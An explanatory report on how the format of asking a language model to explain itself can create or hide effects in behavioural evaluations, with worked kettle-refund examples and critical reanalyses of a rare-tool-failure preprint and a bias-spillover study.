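# How the way a language model is asked to explain itself can create or hide effects in behavioural evaluations

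## What an elicitation format is and why it can change a result

A behavioural evaluation tests what a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, does. The evaluator gives the model the same kind of task many times, varies something about it, and counts the results. Many evaluators also ask the model to explain its answer or say how confident it is, and treat the reply as further data. The elicitation format is the way that request is structured: when it is made, whether the model must reply, which response options it offers, and what layout the reply must follow.

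Decisions about elicitation format can matter a good deal, though evaluators often treat them as routine. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the task input fixed and varied only the instruction. Both the models' judgments and the evidence they picked out changed. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments that put human test questions to models, and warn that prompting "shifts the interpretive risk to the elicitation procedure itself".

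A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own output, whether or not those reasons produced it. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually influenced the output, so even a fluent and sensible self-explanation can be unfaithful.

### Why a request for an explanation is an input

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model therefore bases its predictions on both the prompt and "its own subsequently generated outputs" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

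It follows that the words "and explain your choice" are part of the text from which the model computes its answer, even if the explanation comes afterwards. It also follows that whichever part the model writes first becomes input to the part it writes second. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two versions of the request. If the answer comes first, the probability of a whole reply is

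$$P(a \mid q, r_1)\; P(e \mid q, r_1, a),$$

and if the explanation comes first it is

$$P(e \mid q, r_2)\; P(a \mid q, r_2, e).$$

The order of the answer and the explanation can change the probability of an answer, and this is consistent with the chain rule of probability. The chain rule says that one joint distribution can be factored in either order, but here there are two distributions, because the prompts differ and so do the strings the model writes. In the second case, the probability of a given answer is an average over the explanations the model might have written before it, and nothing in the way the model works forces that average to equal $P(a \mid q, r_1)$. The two may still agree on a given task, but this has to be checked.

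Researchers disagree about how much a later explanation can reveal about an earlier answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that producing an explanation is another execution of the model, and concludes that the text has no grounding in the process that produced the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, accepts that explaining is a separate execution but does not draw the same conclusion. The second execution might reuse the internal representation that drove the answer, or it might build a plausible story from the answer alone, and the transcript would look the same either way. This weaker position is enough for designing an experiment, because it means the evaluator must treat an explanation as a new output produced under new conditions and cannot assume that it reports how the answer was produced.

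### One choice in four formats

Suppose a model handles complaints for a shop. A customer's kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the model can either refund the price (option A) or send a replacement (option B). An evaluator could find out which option the model chooses, and why, in the following four ways.

| Format | What the evaluator writes after the complaint | What precedes the choice, besides the complaint | What precedes the explanation, besides the complaint |
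|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-first | "Weigh the two options in a sentence or two. Then write A or B on the last line." | The request and the model's own reasons | The request |
| Answer-first | "Write A or B on the first line. Then give your reason in a sentence or two." | The request, including its demand for a reason | The request and the chosen letter |
| Asked later, in a batch | "Write A or B", after each of twenty complaints; at the end, "Explain each of your twenty choices." | Earlier complaints and letters, with no demand for a reason | All twenty complaints and letters |
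| Not asked | "Write A or B." | No demand for a reason | The evaluator never requests one |

Each row that the evaluator runs is a condition of the experiment, and so is each setting of any other factor, such as the price of the kettle.

The literature has several names for the first two rows. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain", and other papers use "rationale-first" or "post-hoc". Formats with the same name can still differ. In the answer-first row above, the model has already been asked for a reason when it picks its letter. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead asks only for an answer in the first message and requests the explanation in a second message, after the model has replied. Layout can also set the order without any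 instruction about it. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prescribes a form with an "answer" field followed by an "explanation" field, and swapping the two would turn an answer-first format into a reason-first one.

Many current models complicate this further because they can write out reasoning before the visible reply. All thirteen models in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) run either with this "thinking" mode or without it. With thinking switched on, the answer letter in an answer-first reply may follow a page of reasoning, so the format is answer-first only in what the user sees. Evaluators therefore need to record whether thinking was on to know which format the experiment used.

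In the batch format, the request for reasons comes after the twentieth choice. Until then, the text is identical to that of a not-asked run over the same twenty complaints in the same order, so any difference in the choices must come from chance or a fault in the software. The format can still affect the explanations. The model explains its third choice only after seventeen more complaints, when the easiest text to write may be a general policy that covers all twenty.

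In the "not asked" format, a model told to write one letter has no room to volunteer a reason. To see whether reasons appear unprompted, an evaluator must leave the reply open (for example, "Deal with this complaint"), which is a fifth format.

### What the format can change

The format can change what the model does. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of answer and explanation in tasks that combine pictures and text, while keeping the instruction the same (*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*). The swap raised one model's accuracy on one matching task and lowered it on a closely related one. Order can also matter in tasks without pictures. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that choices about housing shifted when the rationale came first.

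A stable score is poor evidence that a model's behaviour has not changed. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave models that read both images and text the same inputs twice, asking once for the answer alone and once for the answer plus a report on the evidence behind it. On a film-genre task, the scores of eight open-weight models fell by at most nine points in any condition, yet in the typical condition more than half of the answers changed. Strict counting explains part of this, because each answer was a set of genres and adding or dropping one genre counted as a change. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed most of the changes.

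The format can also change a model's report without changing its behaviour. In one task from the same experiment, the models saw a film's plot summary without its poster and had to predict which genres they would give if they also had the poster. The usual prompt told them to repeat their answer if the poster would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues deleted that instruction for two of the models, the median share of cases in which they predicted a change on this task rose from about 10% to 32%. The predictions from every wording were graded against the same recorded behaviour, so only the report had changed. Other work intervenes on the model instead of the prompt. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activity so that it described itself as a risk-taker did not reliably make it take risks.

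Asking a model to rate its confidence or mood may also change the state being rated. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes, which are simple readouts of a model's internal activity, for states such as interest and wellbeing. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading, and the rating then followed the shifted reading more closely than the earlier one. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the reading just as far, which suggests that asking any question causes the shift and that the topic of feelings matters little. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes self-reports that changed with wording irrelevant to the task, and leaves open whether the reports were wrong or the wording had altered the state.

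The format can also affect whether the evaluator records the model's answer correctly. Suppose a program reads each reply about the kettle and takes the first capital A or B that stands alone. This works under answer-first. Under reason-first, a reply may begin "A new kettle would reach her by Friday" and end with the letter B, and the program will record A, the refund, although the model chose B, the replacement. Real cases are usually less dramatic. Liang and colleagues found that reason-first replies more often broke the expected layout, so that simple programs could not extract the answer. In one condition of the experiment by Javadov and colleagues, adding the self-report appeared to lower a small model's score on a mathematics task by 14 points, but about ten of those points came from replies that had been lost before scoring. The drop among the usable replies was about four points,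 and even that figure is a little uncertain because the lost replies may have belonged to harder items.

Clean data can also mislead. Some models return the same answer letter regardless of the options' content, which is called a position lock. If option A is always the refund, a model locked on A will choose the refund every time, which can be mistaken for a preference for refunds. Similarly, if the evaluator measures explanation length in words, the not-asked format will give values near zero because the model wasn't asked to explain. Those values don't show what it would have written if asked.

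### Moderators, nuisance variables and pooling

The evaluator now varies the kettle's price to test whether the model refunds expensive kettles more often than cheap ones. Each cell below shows the share of 100 replies in which the model chose a refund. The numbers are invented.

| | Cheap kettle | Expensive kettle | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-first | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Answer-first | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
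| Both formats pooled | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

Pooling means combining responses from several conditions into one average or one fitted trend, as in the bottom row. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. The main effect of price is 15 points, and the main effect of format is 5 points, since the model refunds in 45% of reason-first replies and 50% of answer-first replies. An interaction means that the effect of one factor differs across the levels of another. Its size here is the difference between the price effects in the two formats, $(60 - 30) - (50 - 50) = 30$ points. Format is therefore a moderator of the price effect, which means a variable that changes the size, direction or shape of another variable's effect.

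The pooled effect of 15 points is calculated correctly, but it isn't the effect under either format. It also depends on how many replies each format contributed. If the evaluator had collected 300 replies per cell under reason-first and 100 under answer-first, the same behaviour would have given a pooled effect of 22.5 points. The two figures weight the formats differently, so the evaluator has to specify the estimand, which is the exact quantity to be estimated, including the conditions it averages over and their weights.

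If answer-first had instead given 50% for cheap kettles and 80% for expensive ones, price would add 30 points under both formats. Format would still raise the overall refund rate by 20 points, but for a researcher who asks only about price it would be a nuisance variable, a source of variation to average out because it does not bear on the question. Pooling the formats would then be sensible, and the larger sample would give a steadier estimate. A shop budgeting for refunds would still need to account for the 20 points. Whether format is a nuisance therefore depends on both the question and the data, and the data can contradict a researcher who calls it one. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) claims that format is not a nuisance across a set of conditions that range from explaining a tool failure at once to never being asked about it.

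The table alone doesn't show what caused the interaction. The 30-point difference might come from the model's choices, or equally from a program that misreads reason-first replies more often when the kettle is expensive. The flat answer-first row is also suspect, because if the evaluator had shuffled which option carried the letter A, a model that always picked the same letter would produce exactly 50% in both cells.

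### Two opposite errors

One error is to report an average over formats that give different results. The average can hide an effect that occurs under one format, or show a trend that occurs under none.

The other error is to keep splitting the results until an effect appears. If an evaluator tests three models in five formats, with a separate test for each of the fifteen combinations, and no real effect exists, the chance that at least one combination passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%, assuming the tests are independent. The evaluator can then easily think of a reason why that format mattered. Eftekharizadeh describes the general danger as "a search over estimators, sites and thresholds that stops the moment something looks favorable", and guarded against it by fixing each decision rule before reading the data that would test it, and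 by analysing the final portion of the data once.

A misleading pooled average is easier to catch afterwards than a pattern found by searching. Anyone who has the separate rows can see that the average misdescribes them. But a pattern found by searching looks the same in a report as one the researcher predicted, and readers can tell them apart only if they know what the researcher planned beforehand and how many other splits showed no pattern.

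## A study of rare tool failures in which the pooled result misled

Mao's August 2026 preprint, mentioned in the previous section for its claim about format, began as a study of rare events. In the study, a language model repeatedly calls a software tool that nearly always works. Mao asked how much the model writes about a failure when one occurs, and whether that amount depends on how rare failures are. Mao expected explanations to lengthen as failures became rarer, then collapse once failures were too rare for the model to detect. The average over all the ways of asking showed neither the rise nor the collapse. When Mao split the data by format, a rise appeared in one format.

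The pooled average was misleading, but several of the patterns found by splitting the results are weaker than the preprint's summary suggests. Most of the evidence for this comes from the preprint itself, which reports its unsuccessful tests in unusual detail.

### The task and the five ways of asking

Mao ran Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, three open-weight models that anyone can download. All three are small by current standards, with about seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mao chose them because studying rare events takes a great many trials, which cost nothing on a local machine, and because other researchers can later rerun exactly the same weights.

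In each session a model made a series of tool calls, and each call failed with probability $p$. A failure might appear as an invalid checksum (a short code that lets software detect corrupted data), a value out of sequence or an explicit error. Mao used eight failure rates. The five more common ones were 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and the three rarest were 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001. Sessions lasted 15 calls at the highest rate, 30 at the next and 50 at the other six. When the software prompted the model for an explanation, the model had to fill in three labelled fields: a confidence score from 0 to 100, a justification and an explanation. Mao mainly measured the length of the explanation in words and the confidence score.

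The table shows the five formats, with Mao's labels shortened, and the results for each.

| Format | When the model explains a failure | Explanation length | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Immediately, every time | Peak of 28.4 words at $p = 0.05$; 17.4 to 19.0 words at the three rarest rates | About 53 at $p = 0.2$; between 73 and 90 at the three rarest rates |
| Grouped | Once, at the end of a batch of calls | 32 to 43 words at every rate | High 80s to low 90s |
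| Delayed | A fixed number of calls later | Shorter and noisier | Close to 100 |
| Post-streak | In reply to a request that mentions the preceding run of successes | Shorter and noisier | Close to 100 |
| Passive | Never on request | Close to zero | Occasional scores, with no trend |

Mao also varied whether the software disclosed failures. In half of the sessions it reported a failed call to the model immediately, and in the other half the model had to detect the failure itself. The primary run covered all 240 combinations, or cells, of three models, five formats, two disclosure modes and eight rates, with 10,350 tool calls in total.

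### What the average hid

Averaged over all five formats, explanations became steadily shorter as failures became rarer, which seemed to refute the hypothesis. But the average combined grouped summaries of 40 words with passive replies that contained almost no explanation. When formats differ this much, a change in the mix of replies can produce a trend in the average even if explanations within each format stay the same length.

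In the forced format, which best matches the hypothesis, explanations lengthened at first, reaching an average of 28.4 words when one call in twenty failed. The average then fell but settled between 17 and 19 words and never approached zero, so Mao reports a rise and a plateau and abandons the prediction of a collapse.

Even this curve averages over models and disclosure modes that behaved differently. Much of its movement comes from Mistral, whose explanations jumped to roughly 35 words at $p = 0.05$ and dropped to roughly 6 at $p = 0.01$. The other two models showed no such swing. When the model had to notice the failure itself, average length rose from about 20 words to nearly 30 as failures became rarer, then settled at 19 to 23. When the software reported the failure, explanations were longest at the common rates and kept shrinking, to about 13 words at the rarest, with no plateau. A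 formal test did not confirm that the two curves bend differently, so the contrast may be noise. If it is, the plateau may be noise too, since it depends on the same few replies.

Grouped explanations stayed long throughout. Mao suggests that a model summing up a whole run is no longer reacting to a single event, and that it has about the same amount of material to cover however rare the failures were. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A summary of fifty calls is likely to be longer than an explanation of one, and this difference might account for the whole gap.

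In the passive format the near-zero length is a floor, because nobody asked the model to explain anything. Mao nearly missed that some passive replies contained the three labelled fields anyway, because the software didn't try to extract them. It recorded an empty confidence score for every passive reply, whatever the model had written. It had also saved the full text, so Mao could run the same extraction program on the stored replies without repeating any sessions. Of the 2,118 passive replies, 348 contained all three fields. Llama wrote 316 of these, and Qwen and Mistral wrote 16 each.

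Mao interprets Llama's replies as unprompted self-monitoring. In some sessions, Llama's confidence score fell from 100 to 90 to 80 and eventually to zero, where it remained. In others, it stayed at 100. Only seven of Llama's sessions had both a real failure and a usable score before it. In five of these, the score returned to within five points of its earlier level after one to six calls. In the other two, it never did.

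The replies may not have been "unprompted". Three separately trained models are unlikely to have chosen the same three field labels by chance, so the labels were probably in the text they had been given. Qwen and Mistral produced their structured replies exactly once per session, always on the second call and always with a confidence of 100. Mao's later recovery run also took a baseline confidence reading on the second call, so those 32 replies may have been answers to a probe. This explains Llama's long series less well, but a model that has written a form once can easily keep filling it in. Mao considers a similar explanation, that the model continues a pattern in its own earlier text. One reason is that the declining scores did not reappear in the recovery run, where software had written much of that text.

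The count of 348 is also a little uncertain, because a breakdown of the same 2,118 replies by disclosure mode lists only 195 confidence scores (122 and 73).

### Ninety cells without a failure

The more serious problem in the first analysis was that no tool call failed in any session at the three lowest failure rates, so 90 of the 240 cells contained no failure to explain.

If each of $n$ calls fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is

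$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n.$$

The probability that a session of 50 calls has no failures is 0.951 at $p = 0.001$, 0.975 at $p = 0.0005$ and 0.995 at $p = 0.0001$. Mao calculates that about 28.5, 29.3 and 29.9 of the 30 cells at each rate, respectively, should have had no failures, which is close to the 30 out of 30 observed at each.

The match is even less surprising because all thirty cells at a given rate shared one random seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers, so they appear to have received the same schedule of failures. If so, there were only three independent draws, and the chance that none of them would produce a failure was about 92%. With ninety independent draws, it would have been about 9%.

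Mao calls the result an empty-tail artefact. When the sample in a rare-event study is too small, the rarest levels contain no events, and on a graph this looks just like an effect that has disappeared. The artefact was especially dangerous here because the hypothesis predicted that the effect would disappear. An early version of Mao's analysis showed an even sharper fall at the rare end of the forced curve, which flattened into a plateau once there were real failures to explain.

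Evaluators can easily spot the zeros by counting the events in every cell before drawing the curve. They can also use the formula to work out the sample size in advance. Mao allowed 50 calls per session, but a 95% chance of at least one failure requires about $3/p$ calls, or 3,000 at $p = 0.001$ and 30,000 at $p = 0.0001$.

### The recovery run

Local hardware could not run sessions of that length, so Mao built a second version of the experiment that guaranteed one failure in each of the 90 empty cells. A note in the model's input described a long history of successes, about 1,000, 2,000 or 10,000 calls depending on the rate. The software then added a series of successful calls from templates, so the input contained a literal run of successes as well as a description of one. The model itself was active for the eight calls before the failure, the failure and the fifteen calls after it. Templates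 covered most of the rest of the session. Mao later added five more guaranteed failures, with new random seeds, for each of the 18 forced cells, bringing the forced data to 36 real failures at each of the three rarest rates.

This filled the gap, but it changed what "rarity" meant. In the primary run, a higher failure rate meant more failures in a session. In the recovery run, every session had one failure in about fifty calls, and the rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 differed mainly in the history that the software supplied. The primary run's forced sessions at $p = 0.005$ also averaged one failure in fifty calls. So between the fifth rate and the sixth, the supplied history changed, but how often the tool failed within a session did not.

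All the data at the five more common failure rates come from the primary run, and all the failures at the three rarest come from the recovery run. The correlation between the run and the logarithm of the failure rate is $-0.93$. If models respond differently to a session padded with templates, that difference will look like an effect of rarity, and no analysis of these data can fully separate the two effects.

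Mao acknowledges this and says the trade was deliberate. The templates dealt with the most pressing problem, the text just before the failure, and removing the remaining differences would have required the tens of thousands of calls that the design was meant to avoid. Mao also included the version in a regression and found no significant effect on length (p = 0.459) or confidence (p = 0.921), which he calls mild reassurance. It is very mild, because the estimated effect on confidence was 1.65 points with a standard error of 16.71, so the data are compatible with a difference of about thirty points in either direction. A few sessions at rates of $p = 0.01$ or $0.005$, with a guaranteed failure and the template padding, would have been a better check, because the two versions could then have been compared at the same rate.

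### Testing the shape and the moderation claim

Mao tested the shape of the forced curve on the 210 replies that followed a real failure, 102 from the primary run and 108 from the recovery work. The regression was

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + \beta_2 x_i^2 + \beta_3 H_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the length or the confidence score of reply $i$, $x_i$ is $\log_{10} p_i$, $H_i$ marks which version of the experiment produced the reply, and $\epsilon_i$ is the leftover noise. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures curvature. It is zero for a straight line and negative for a hump, and also for a rise that levels off.

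For length, $\beta_2$ was 0.19 with a standard error of 0.79 (p = 0.814). The estimate is small and has the wrong sign for either shape, and the whole model explained 0.3% of the variation between replies. For confidence, $\beta_2$ was $-3.89$ with a standard error of 3.29 (p = 0.238). The sign fits a levelling-off, but chance would often produce an estimate that large.

Neither result shows that the true curve is flat. Rarity is correlated with the version of the experiment, and $x$ with $x^2$, which greatly inflates the standard errors. Mao says this, and also rules out too few replies at the rarest rates as an explanation, since those rates had 36 replies each, more than any other rate, while $p = 0.005$ had only six. The preprint states that the data can't distinguish the rise and plateau from a flat trend with noise, yet its conclusion calls the rise "real" and "confirmed", which the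 regression does not support.

A significant curvature term would not have been enough to establish a turning point. *Two Lines*, an article on statistical methods in psychology, shows that a quadratic regression can indicate a U-shape where the true curve never turns, as with $y = \log(x)$. The article recommends fitting one line to the low values and another to the high ones, to see whether the slopes have opposite signs. They should under Mao's original hypothesis, with explanations lengthening on one side of the turning point and shortening on the other. But the line for the rare side would depend heavily on the recovery run, so the change of method could still have caused a change of slope.

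Mao's most important claim for other evaluators is that the way of asking is a "first-class moderator", which implies an interaction between rarity and format. Mao tested for this interaction between the forced and grouped formats and found none, either for confidence (p = 0.343) or for length (p = 0.405). The preprint reports these figures in a note to its discussion of grouped replies, where it describes grouping as changing the level and spread of the results, not their response to rarity. That description is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim of moderation. The test may have missed a real interaction, and it did not cover the other three formats. Still, a curve that rises and levels off in one format and stays flat in another does not establish moderation unless a test shows that the two curves differ.

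### What the study supports better

The differences in level are much clearer. Grouped explanations always averaged at least 32 words, compared with at most 28.4 for forced ones. Confidence also differed in both average and spread. The figures below come from the 210 forced replies to real failures and from 210 grouped replies.

| Model | Forced: mean confidence (standard deviation) | Grouped: mean confidence (standard deviation) |
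|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87.4 (17.5) | 99.9 (0.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 (47.0) | 97.5 (2.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 (31.3) | 57.9 (38.0) |
| All three | 52.4 (44.7) | 85.1 (29.2) |

The overall fall in spread, from 44.7 to 29.2 points, was highly significant (p < 0.0001) and held within each disclosure mode. Mao describes grouping as making confidence steadier, but notes that this is true of two of the three models, since Llama's scores varied slightly more when grouped. Qwen's and Mistral's scores were steadier mostly because they were stuck near the top of the scale, and a mean of 99.9 leaves almost no room for variation.

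Disclosure mode also shifted confidence. In Mao's regression, confidence scores were 26.55 points lower when the software announced the failure (p = 0.006), though the averages for the three models imply a simple difference of 22.5 points. Llama's confidence was zero in all 35 of its replies to an announced failure in the forced format, against an average of 33.1 when it had to notice the failure itself. Those zeros are hardly independent evidence, since they may all come from one habit, or from a sensible reading of the form if Llama took "confidence" to mean confidence that the call had worked.

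The way a model was asked to explain itself seems to have affected whether it treated the failure as unusual. Mao read 72 replies to guaranteed failures and classified each as flagging the problem, treating it as normal, or doing some of both. When the software reported the failure and required an immediate explanation, all nine replies flagged it, which is unsurprising because the report had already called it a failure. When the models had to notice the failure themselves, Llama flagged it in two of three replies, while Qwen called the result normal in two of three, despite accurately describing the faulty checksum. Across the delayed, post-streak and grouped formats, Qwen treated the failure as normal in 17 of 18 replies. A word count would have missed this. Three replies per model are too few to estimate how often these results would recur, but later experiments could usefully separate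 describing a fault from recognising it as one.

Mao ran 18 significance tests on explanation length and confidence without correcting for multiple comparisons. Several use overlapping data. In two cases, Mao collected more data after a borderline result. The p-values for whether disclosure changed the shape of the forced curve rose from 0.061 and 0.122 to 0.375 and 0.584. An apparent effect of disclosure on explanation length, significant in the smaller sample (p = 0.0095), was also no longer significant. Mao reports all of this and argues that a mechanical correction would add little, because each result is reported with its effect size and standard error and readers should treat every p-value as exploratory.

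That reply is partly fair, but a simple correction helps separate the stronger results from the weaker ones. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by 18 gives about 0.0028. The difference in spread between forced and grouped confidence easily meets this stricter threshold, but the effect of disclosure on confidence does not. The correction does not make up for having tested only three models.

### The rise in confidence

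One of Mao's results still seems to support the original hypothesis. In the forced format, reported confidence was about 53 when failures were most common, and 90.0, 72.9 and 82.8 at the three lowest failure rates. The following check is this report's own calculation from the preprint's figures, and Mao has not had a chance to respond to it.

The original recovery run had six forced cells at each rate, one for each combination of three models and two disclosure modes, with one failure per cell. Llama's confidence after an announced failure was always zero. Even if the other five scores were all 100, the average at the moment of failure would be only $500/6$, or 83.3. The preprint reports 90.0 for $p = 0.001$, so its average must include something besides replies to failures.

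The likely source is the baseline confidence score, taken on the second call before anything had gone wrong, which was 100 in every forced session of the recovery work. Mao states that these sessions asked for confidence only twice, at the baseline and at the failure, so if the average included both, half the scores in it were always 100. The third column below shows the result of removing the baseline scores. The last column gives Mao's own averages for failures alone, from the enlarged data with 36 failures at each rate.

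| Failure rate | Reported confidence | With the baseline readings removed | Failures only, enlarged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| 0.0005 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| 0.0001 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 50.2 |

The baseline readings also make up a larger share of the scores as failures become rarer. A session of 15 calls at $p = 0.2$ has three failures on average, so one baseline reading would make up about a quarter of its scores. At the rarest rates it makes up half. If the primary run took no baseline readings, the difference is even larger, from zero to half. Either way, the average would move towards 100 at the rare end even if the models responded to every failure in the same way.

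The preprint gives enough figures to check how much of the rise is left. Mean confidence was 52.4 over all 210 replies to real failures and 53.4 over the 108 at the three rarest rates. The remaining 102, from the five more common rates, must have averaged about 51.4. A difference of two points is negligible when individual scores have a standard deviation of 44.7. Confidence could still vary among the five common rates, which this calculation pools, but the large rise from the 50s to the 70s, 80s and 90s mostly disappears.

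A baseline of 100 is also weak evidence that a model had any particular trust in the tool before it failed. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, the models gave 95 or more in 91.7% of usable replies. The percentages were slightly lower for harder questions, so they carried some information about difficulty, but most were at the top of the scale whether the answer was right or wrong. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, and a fuller prompt might get more informative percentages.

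A confidence rating near the maximum can also be inconsistent with what the model does next. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. In another format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so passing was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was below two thirds. The model passed on 26.8% of the questions for which it had stated 90 or more. Mao leaves open whether the confidence scores reflect any uncertainty in the model or are just a default way of filling in the field, and limits the preprint's claims to how the number moves. That position is reasonable for the fall from 100 at baseline to about 53 at a failure, but not for the rise with rarity, where the reported number moved largely with the mix of readings in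 the average.

The same mixing may affect the explanation lengths. Mao's curves by format include every reply to a request, whether or not a failure had just occurred. If models write less when nothing has gone wrong, the growing share of baseline replies would lower the forced average as failures become rarer, which could explain part of the drop from 28.4 words to about 18. The regression avoids this problem by using only replies to real failures, and it found no curve. Mao offers the raw logs on request, so readers could redraw both forced curves from the failure replies alone.

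## How averaging across formats hides an effect or produces a false one

In Mao's study, reported confidence rose as failures became rarer, largely because baseline readings of 100 made up a growing share of the average. Averaging replies across several formats can mislead in the same way when the mix of formats changes, and it can also mislead in two other ways.

Let $m_f(x)$ be the average result under format $f$ when the variable of interest, such as the price of the kettle, has the value $x$. Let $w_f(x)$ be the share of the replies at $x$ that come from format $f$. The pooled average is

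$$Y(x) = \sum_f w_f(x)\, m_f(x).$$

If the evaluator compares a cheap kettle ($x = 0$) with an expensive one ($x = 1$), the change in the pooled average splits exactly into two sums:

$$Y(1) - Y(0) = \underbrace{\sum_f \bar w_f\,[m_f(1) - m_f(0)]}_{\text{within-format term}} + \underbrace{\sum_f \bar m_f\,[w_f(1) - w_f(0)]}_{\text{mix term}}$$

Here $\bar w_f$ is the format's average share across the two prices, and $\bar m_f$ is its average result. The within-format term adds up the price effects within each format. The mix term adds up the changes in how much each format contributes, and it is zero when the shares are the same at both prices.

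### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose each format supplies 100 replies at each price, and the model refunds at these invented rates.

| | Cheap kettle | Expensive kettle | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-first | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Answer-first | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Both formats pooled | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

The two effects cancel in the within-format term, which is $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times (-30) = 0$. An evaluator who concluded from the bottom row that price doesn't matter would be wrong about both formats. Collecting more replies would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

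Partial cancellation is more likely than exact cancellation, which requires a coincidence, and it is harder to notice because the average still shows a clear effect. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) reports an example. It splits results by type of question rather than by elicitation format, but the arithmetic is the same.

The study tested whether training a model to be fairer about gender would make it less fair about other attributes, an effect called bias spillover. It used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and asks who is a bad preschool teacher. Nothing in the text supports either choice, so the correct option is "Not answerable". The other half of the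 questions include enough information to determine the answer.

Paraschou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 of the gender questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. They compared each model's accuracy before and after training, using 961 held-back gender questions and all the questions about other attributes.

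Accuracy pooled across both types of question rose for every attribute in every model. The table breaks down the pooled gains for physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions the text settles | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% to 77.8% (−11.0) | 47.3% to 72.5% (+25.1) | 68.7% to 75.1% (+6.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% to 43.3% (−14.3) | 68.0% to 88.2% (+20.3) | 62.8% to 65.7% (+3.0) |
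| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% to 85.7% (−2.4) | 66.9% to 75.6% (+8.8) | 77.5% to 80.7% (+3.2) |

On an ambiguous question, a wrong answer means the model named someone without grounds in the text. All three models did this more often after training. Accuracy doesn't show whether they named the person a stereotype would suggest. Training may simply have made the models more likely to name someone on any question about appearance, which would raise accuracy on questions the text answers and lower it on ambiguous ones.

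The mix of question types in Mistral's results also changed slightly. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a usable letter, and the percentages exclude those replies. Ambiguous questions supplied 757 of its 1,471 usable replies before training and 787 of 1,575 afterwards, so their share fell from 51.5% to 50.0%. Applying the formula to question types instead of formats gives −5.6 points from the ambiguous questions, +12.4 from the others and only −0.3 from the change in mix. The concealment therefore comes almost entirely from the opposite effects on the two question types. Counting every unusable reply as wrong makes the fall on ambiguous questions smaller, but Mistral's score on them still drops from about 85% to 78%.

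The fall for physical appearance is unlikely to result from searching through many comparisons. The two types of question are part of BBQ's design, and the fall was statistically significant in all three models (p < 0.001). The evidence is weaker for the other losses that Paraschou and colleagues highlight. On ambiguous questions, Llama lost 5.6 points for sexual orientation (p = 0.003) and 4.0 for disability (p = 0.011). There were 27 such comparisons, counting transgender identity as a separate attribute. Dividing the 5% threshold by 27 gives about 0.0019, and neither result meets it. The Qwen results include an impossible p-value of 1.611 and need correcting, although Qwen's averages for physical appearance are consistent with one another.

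### A real effect diluted by formats that cannot move

Now suppose the evaluator uses five formats, again collecting 100 replies per price in each. In one format, the price affects whether the model gives a refund. In two others the model never refunds, and in the last two it always does.

| | Cheap kettle | Expensive kettle | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responsive format | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
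| Two formats at the floor | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Two formats at the ceiling | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| All five pooled | 46% | 52% | +6 points |

The problem again comes from the within-format term. Four of its five price effects are zero, so it comes to $0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 0 = 6$. Each extra format that cannot show a price effect shrinks the average further.

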